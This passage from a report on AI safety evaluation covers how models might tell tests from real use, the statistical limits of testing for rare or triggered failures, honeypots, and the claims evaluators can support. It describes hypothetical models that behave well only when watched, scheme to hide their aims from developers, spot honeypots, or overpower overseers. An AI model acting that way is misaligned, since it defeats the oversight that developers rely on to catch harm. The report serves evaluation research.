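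There is little evidence yet that current models recognise real use in this way. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), Schoen and Nitishinskaya of OpenAI searched real traffic for metagaming, or reasoning about grading and monitoring. They confirmed it in about 0.01% of sampled internal coding conversations and about 0.03% of sampled ChatGPT responses. The models showed no awareness of being in deployment in any of the confirmed examples.

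Searching for reasoning about monitoring is a poor test of deployment awareness, because a model helping someone cancel a train ticket has no reason to write that the ticket is real. A better test would ask judges to find the real transcripts they are most certain are real, then check how often they are equally certain that an evaluation is real. If a judge reads 300 randomly chosen real transcripts and recognises none as real, we can be 95% confident that at most about 1% are recognisable to that judge, though a stronger judge might recognise more.

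### Consequences matter more than the label

A model could know that it has been deployed and still expect someone to check its work. A test could also affect real people, as when a company tries a new version of a model on some of its users. *Deployment Awareness Matters More Than Evaluation Awareness* accepts that what should matter to a model with goals of its own is whether an action could backfire and how much it would achieve, not whether the developer calls the situation deployment.

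In a comment on the post, Bronson Schoen, one of the researchers behind OpenAI's metagaming study, argues that this makes a separate concept of deployment awareness unnecessary. Schoen worries that researchers will measure a growing list of kinds of awareness and feel safe when all the results are low. They might show that a model can't tell whether it has been deployed, but miss that its behaviour depends on something more specific, such as which institution is using it. The post's author mostly agrees, but replies that many people have heard of evaluation awareness without thinking about the wider problem, and that adding the concept of deployment awareness makes misunderstanding less likely.

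OpenAI's study gives a practical reason to look beyond the labels "test" and "real use". Developers monitor their models during real use, build evaluations from the transcripts, and may train later models on them. If a model behaves well mainly because it believes somebody is watching, it could behave worse wherever it believes nobody is, even if that belief is wrong.

The coverage condition already allows for this because it applies to every set of situations, whatever makes them different. Common ways of measuring it don't, because a judge that answers "Is this an evaluation?" looks for only one kind of difference. Evaluators should therefore also ask whether anyone appears to be monitoring the work, whether the action can be undone, and whether a mistake would hurt someone, then compare the answers for tests and real use. If 5% of real tasks but no tests appear unmonitored, r is at least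 5%, even if a judge asked about evaluations scores 50%.

### Rare failures and the number of tests

Perfectly realistic tests can still miss rare behaviour. If a model does something harmful in 1 of every 10,000 situations, the chance that it never does so in 1,000 independent tests is

(1 − 1/10,000)^1,000 ≈ 0.90

A model that causes harm in about one in 10,000 conversations would do so about 100 times a day if it had a million conversations a day. Evaluators would need to run about 30,000 tests to have a 95% chance of seeing the harm even once.

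A better judge can't get around this limit. *Stronger Judges Do Not See More* (2026) proves a general version for tests that distinguish an original AI system from a tampered one. If the two systems' responses differ by a total variation distance of ε on average across inputs, then N inputs can improve any test's chance of telling them apart by at most Nε. With ε = 1/10,000 and N = 1,000, the improvement is at most ten percentage points. The proof covers every method that relies only on inputs and outputs, even one with a superhuman judge.

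The problem gets worse if the situations that lead to failure are less common in testing than in real use. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) studies models with such a trigger. Suppose a certain combination of tools makes a model delete files, and the combination occurs in 1 of 1,000 real tasks but only 1 of 100,000 tests. Running 1,000 tests will miss the failure 99% of the time, and it would take about 300,000 to have a good chance of seeing it. Here k is 100, so if the tests find no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate in deployment is 100 times the limit on the rate in evaluation.

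Honeypots and continuation audits help when evaluators already know which situations are risky, but not with a trigger that nobody has thought of.

### Tests must be safe, and deployment is not

Some gaps in coverage come from the purpose of the tests. Evaluators who want to know whether a model would sabotage a power grid can't give it control of a real one. But a useful deployment has to give a model some power to act in the real world. *Bounding eval awareness of ~human-level AI across the safe-to-dangerous shift*, which contains the human red-team proposal described earlier, calls this difference the "safe-to-dangerous shift".

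Eliezer Yudkowsky made an early version of the argument in *AGI Ruin* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2022), a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to be lethal. He argues that nobody can train a powerful system by letting it do lethal things and correcting it afterwards, so good behaviour learned in safe conditions has to carry over to dangerous ones. He adds that some problems may first appear in dangerous conditions, because those are the only conditions in which a system really has the option of overpowering the people in charge.

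In *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* (2022), several of DeepMind's alignment researchers rated the arguments on the list. The claim that some problems occur only in dangerous domains was among those they agreed with most. They often agreed with an argument as stated but disagreed about how serious its implications were.

The argument doesn't prove that a convincing safe test is impossible, because a difference that a model can't observe can't change its behaviour. If a simulated bank transfer returns the same confirmation as a real one, and the model has no other way to check, it can't tell the two apart. Hiding the difference should be fairly easy in a short exchange, but it gets much harder when a model can work for days with internet access and look for effects of its own actions.

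The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Giving AIs safe motivations* (2025), calls the problem "generalization without room for mistakes" and considers it the central difficulty in controlling the motivations of advanced AI systems. He also gives several reasons it may be manageable.

A model doesn't have to behave well in every imaginable dangerous situation, only in those it actually meets. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025), Carlsmith compares this to image classifiers, which can still be reliable enough for real use even though carefully altered pictures can fool them in ways that wouldn't fool a person. Developers can also influence which situations a model meets. Kovařík and colleagues mention restricting deployment to match the tests, for example by giving a coding agent only the kinds of tools it used in testing. This reduces r without making any test more realistic,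 but it makes the model less useful.

People also trust other people and machines without running dangerous tests. Carlsmith is confident that a close friend, Bob, wouldn't commit murder given the chance, although Bob has never had the chance. Engineers landed people on the Moon at the first attempt. In both cases the confidence comes partly from understanding how the person or machine works. That understanding is much harder to get for an AI system whose reasoning is opaque and which may be trying to mislead its developers.

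Developers can also practise predicting how behaviour carries over from one safe setting to another. Carlsmith imagines an AI system that has been trained not to press a tempting button but never tested with fans of the Miami Dolphins football team. Its developers could leave fans of some other teams out of training, then check that the system doesn't press the button the first time it meets each group. If it passes, they have little reason to expect trouble with Dolphins fans. But the change when a system gains real power may not resemble any that developers can safely study. The method also assumes that the system isn't deliberately behaving well to mislead them.

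Honeypots address the shift more directly by making a safe option look dangerous. Carlsmith doesn't think we can count on them, since a system more intelligent than its testers might notice the deception. Some opportunities, such as those that depend on technology nobody has invented yet, may also be much harder to fake than to recognise as fake. Tools that change a model's internal representation of its situation might eventually work better than an elaborate fake environment.

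The human red team is another partial answer, because people can safely compare a test with an environment that gives them real power. A commenter on the proposal objects that a model might be used a billion times, and that a much smaller number of tests can't show how recognisable the most obviously real uses will be. The objection is correct for harms that matter even if they happen only once, because if one use in a million is recognisably real, a billion uses include about 1,000 of them. The objection matters much less for an average rate, since one use in a million adds only 0.0001 percentage points.

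Carlsmith also recommends against making a model more capable and giving it dangerous options at the same time. Developers would finish improving the model while its options were still safe, test that version thoroughly, and only then give it more power. Releasing a model in stages fits this advice, because its behaviour in real use at one stage is evidence for the next. However, the model would still be using each new power for the first time, and a failure could be impossible to undo.

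These replies are strongest for a model that makes honest mistakes and much weaker for one that is scheming, meaning it deliberately hides its aims from its developers. According to the red-team proposal, limiting evaluation awareness isn't enough to rule out scheming. The proposal also assumes that a model is a coherent agent that behaves differently because it has recognised whether it is being tested. If a model is more like an actor that can take on many characters, it might adopt a harmful one in deployment without recognising that it isn't being tested.

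### What each kind of claim requires

A claim about ordinary errors might be that a coding assistant falsely reports finishing a task in fewer than 1% of cases. If it passes n tests without making the error, the claim needs

3k/n + r < 1%

With k = 2 and r = 0.4%, 1,000 tests just reach the limit, so slightly more are needed. If the assistant makes the error in some tests, evaluators replace 3/n with the upper end of a confidence interval for the error rate. They can probably relax the limit on r too, because ordinary errors seldom depend on whether a conversation is recognisably real. The best evidence here comes from replays with forecasts that developers check after release.

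Comparing two models can be harder than estimating one model's rate, since each may respond differently to the same clue. The gap between their misbehavior rates can differ by as much as 2δ between tests and deployment. If one model misbehaves in 2% of tests and the other in 10%, the first is certain to misbehave less in deployment only if δ is below 0.04.

Comparisons between models are usually more reliable than this worst case, and invented audits and real chat prompts ranked 53 of 55 pairs of models the same way. But the model with the better score may only be better at recognising tests. Matching the two models' awareness rates wouldn't rule this out, because behaviour also depends on what kind of test a model thinks it is in, as *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* found.

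To claim that a model never deliberately deceives people, evaluators would have to rule out even rare cases. The average number of uses that the tests don't cover could be as high as r times the total number of uses. For a model with a billion uses, getting that number below one would require an r below one in a billion, which no sample of transcripts can establish. Tests can therefore reveal deliberate deception but can't rule it out. Evaluators would have to rely mainly on other evidence, such as what researchers find inside the model, and on limits to the harm it could do if the conclusion is wrong.

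| Claim | How closely the tests must match deployment | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| The model makes an ordinary error in fewer than x of its uses | k times the upper limit on the evaluation rate, plus r, must be below x. The AUC need not be near 0.5. | Replays of recent real conversations, a grader that can detect the error, and earlier forecasts that proved accurate after release |
| One model misbehaves less than another | The difference in test results must exceed 2δ, or evaluators must show that recognising a test affects both models about equally. | The same situations for both models, each model's awareness measured separately, and a ranking that stays the same when evaluators change what the models believe about the test |
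| The model does not deliberately deceive people | r times the number of uses must be far below one, which no sample of transcripts can establish. | A search by the strongest available judges for recognisably real situations, experiments that change only the model's beliefs, study of its internal workings, and restricted powers and monitoring after release |
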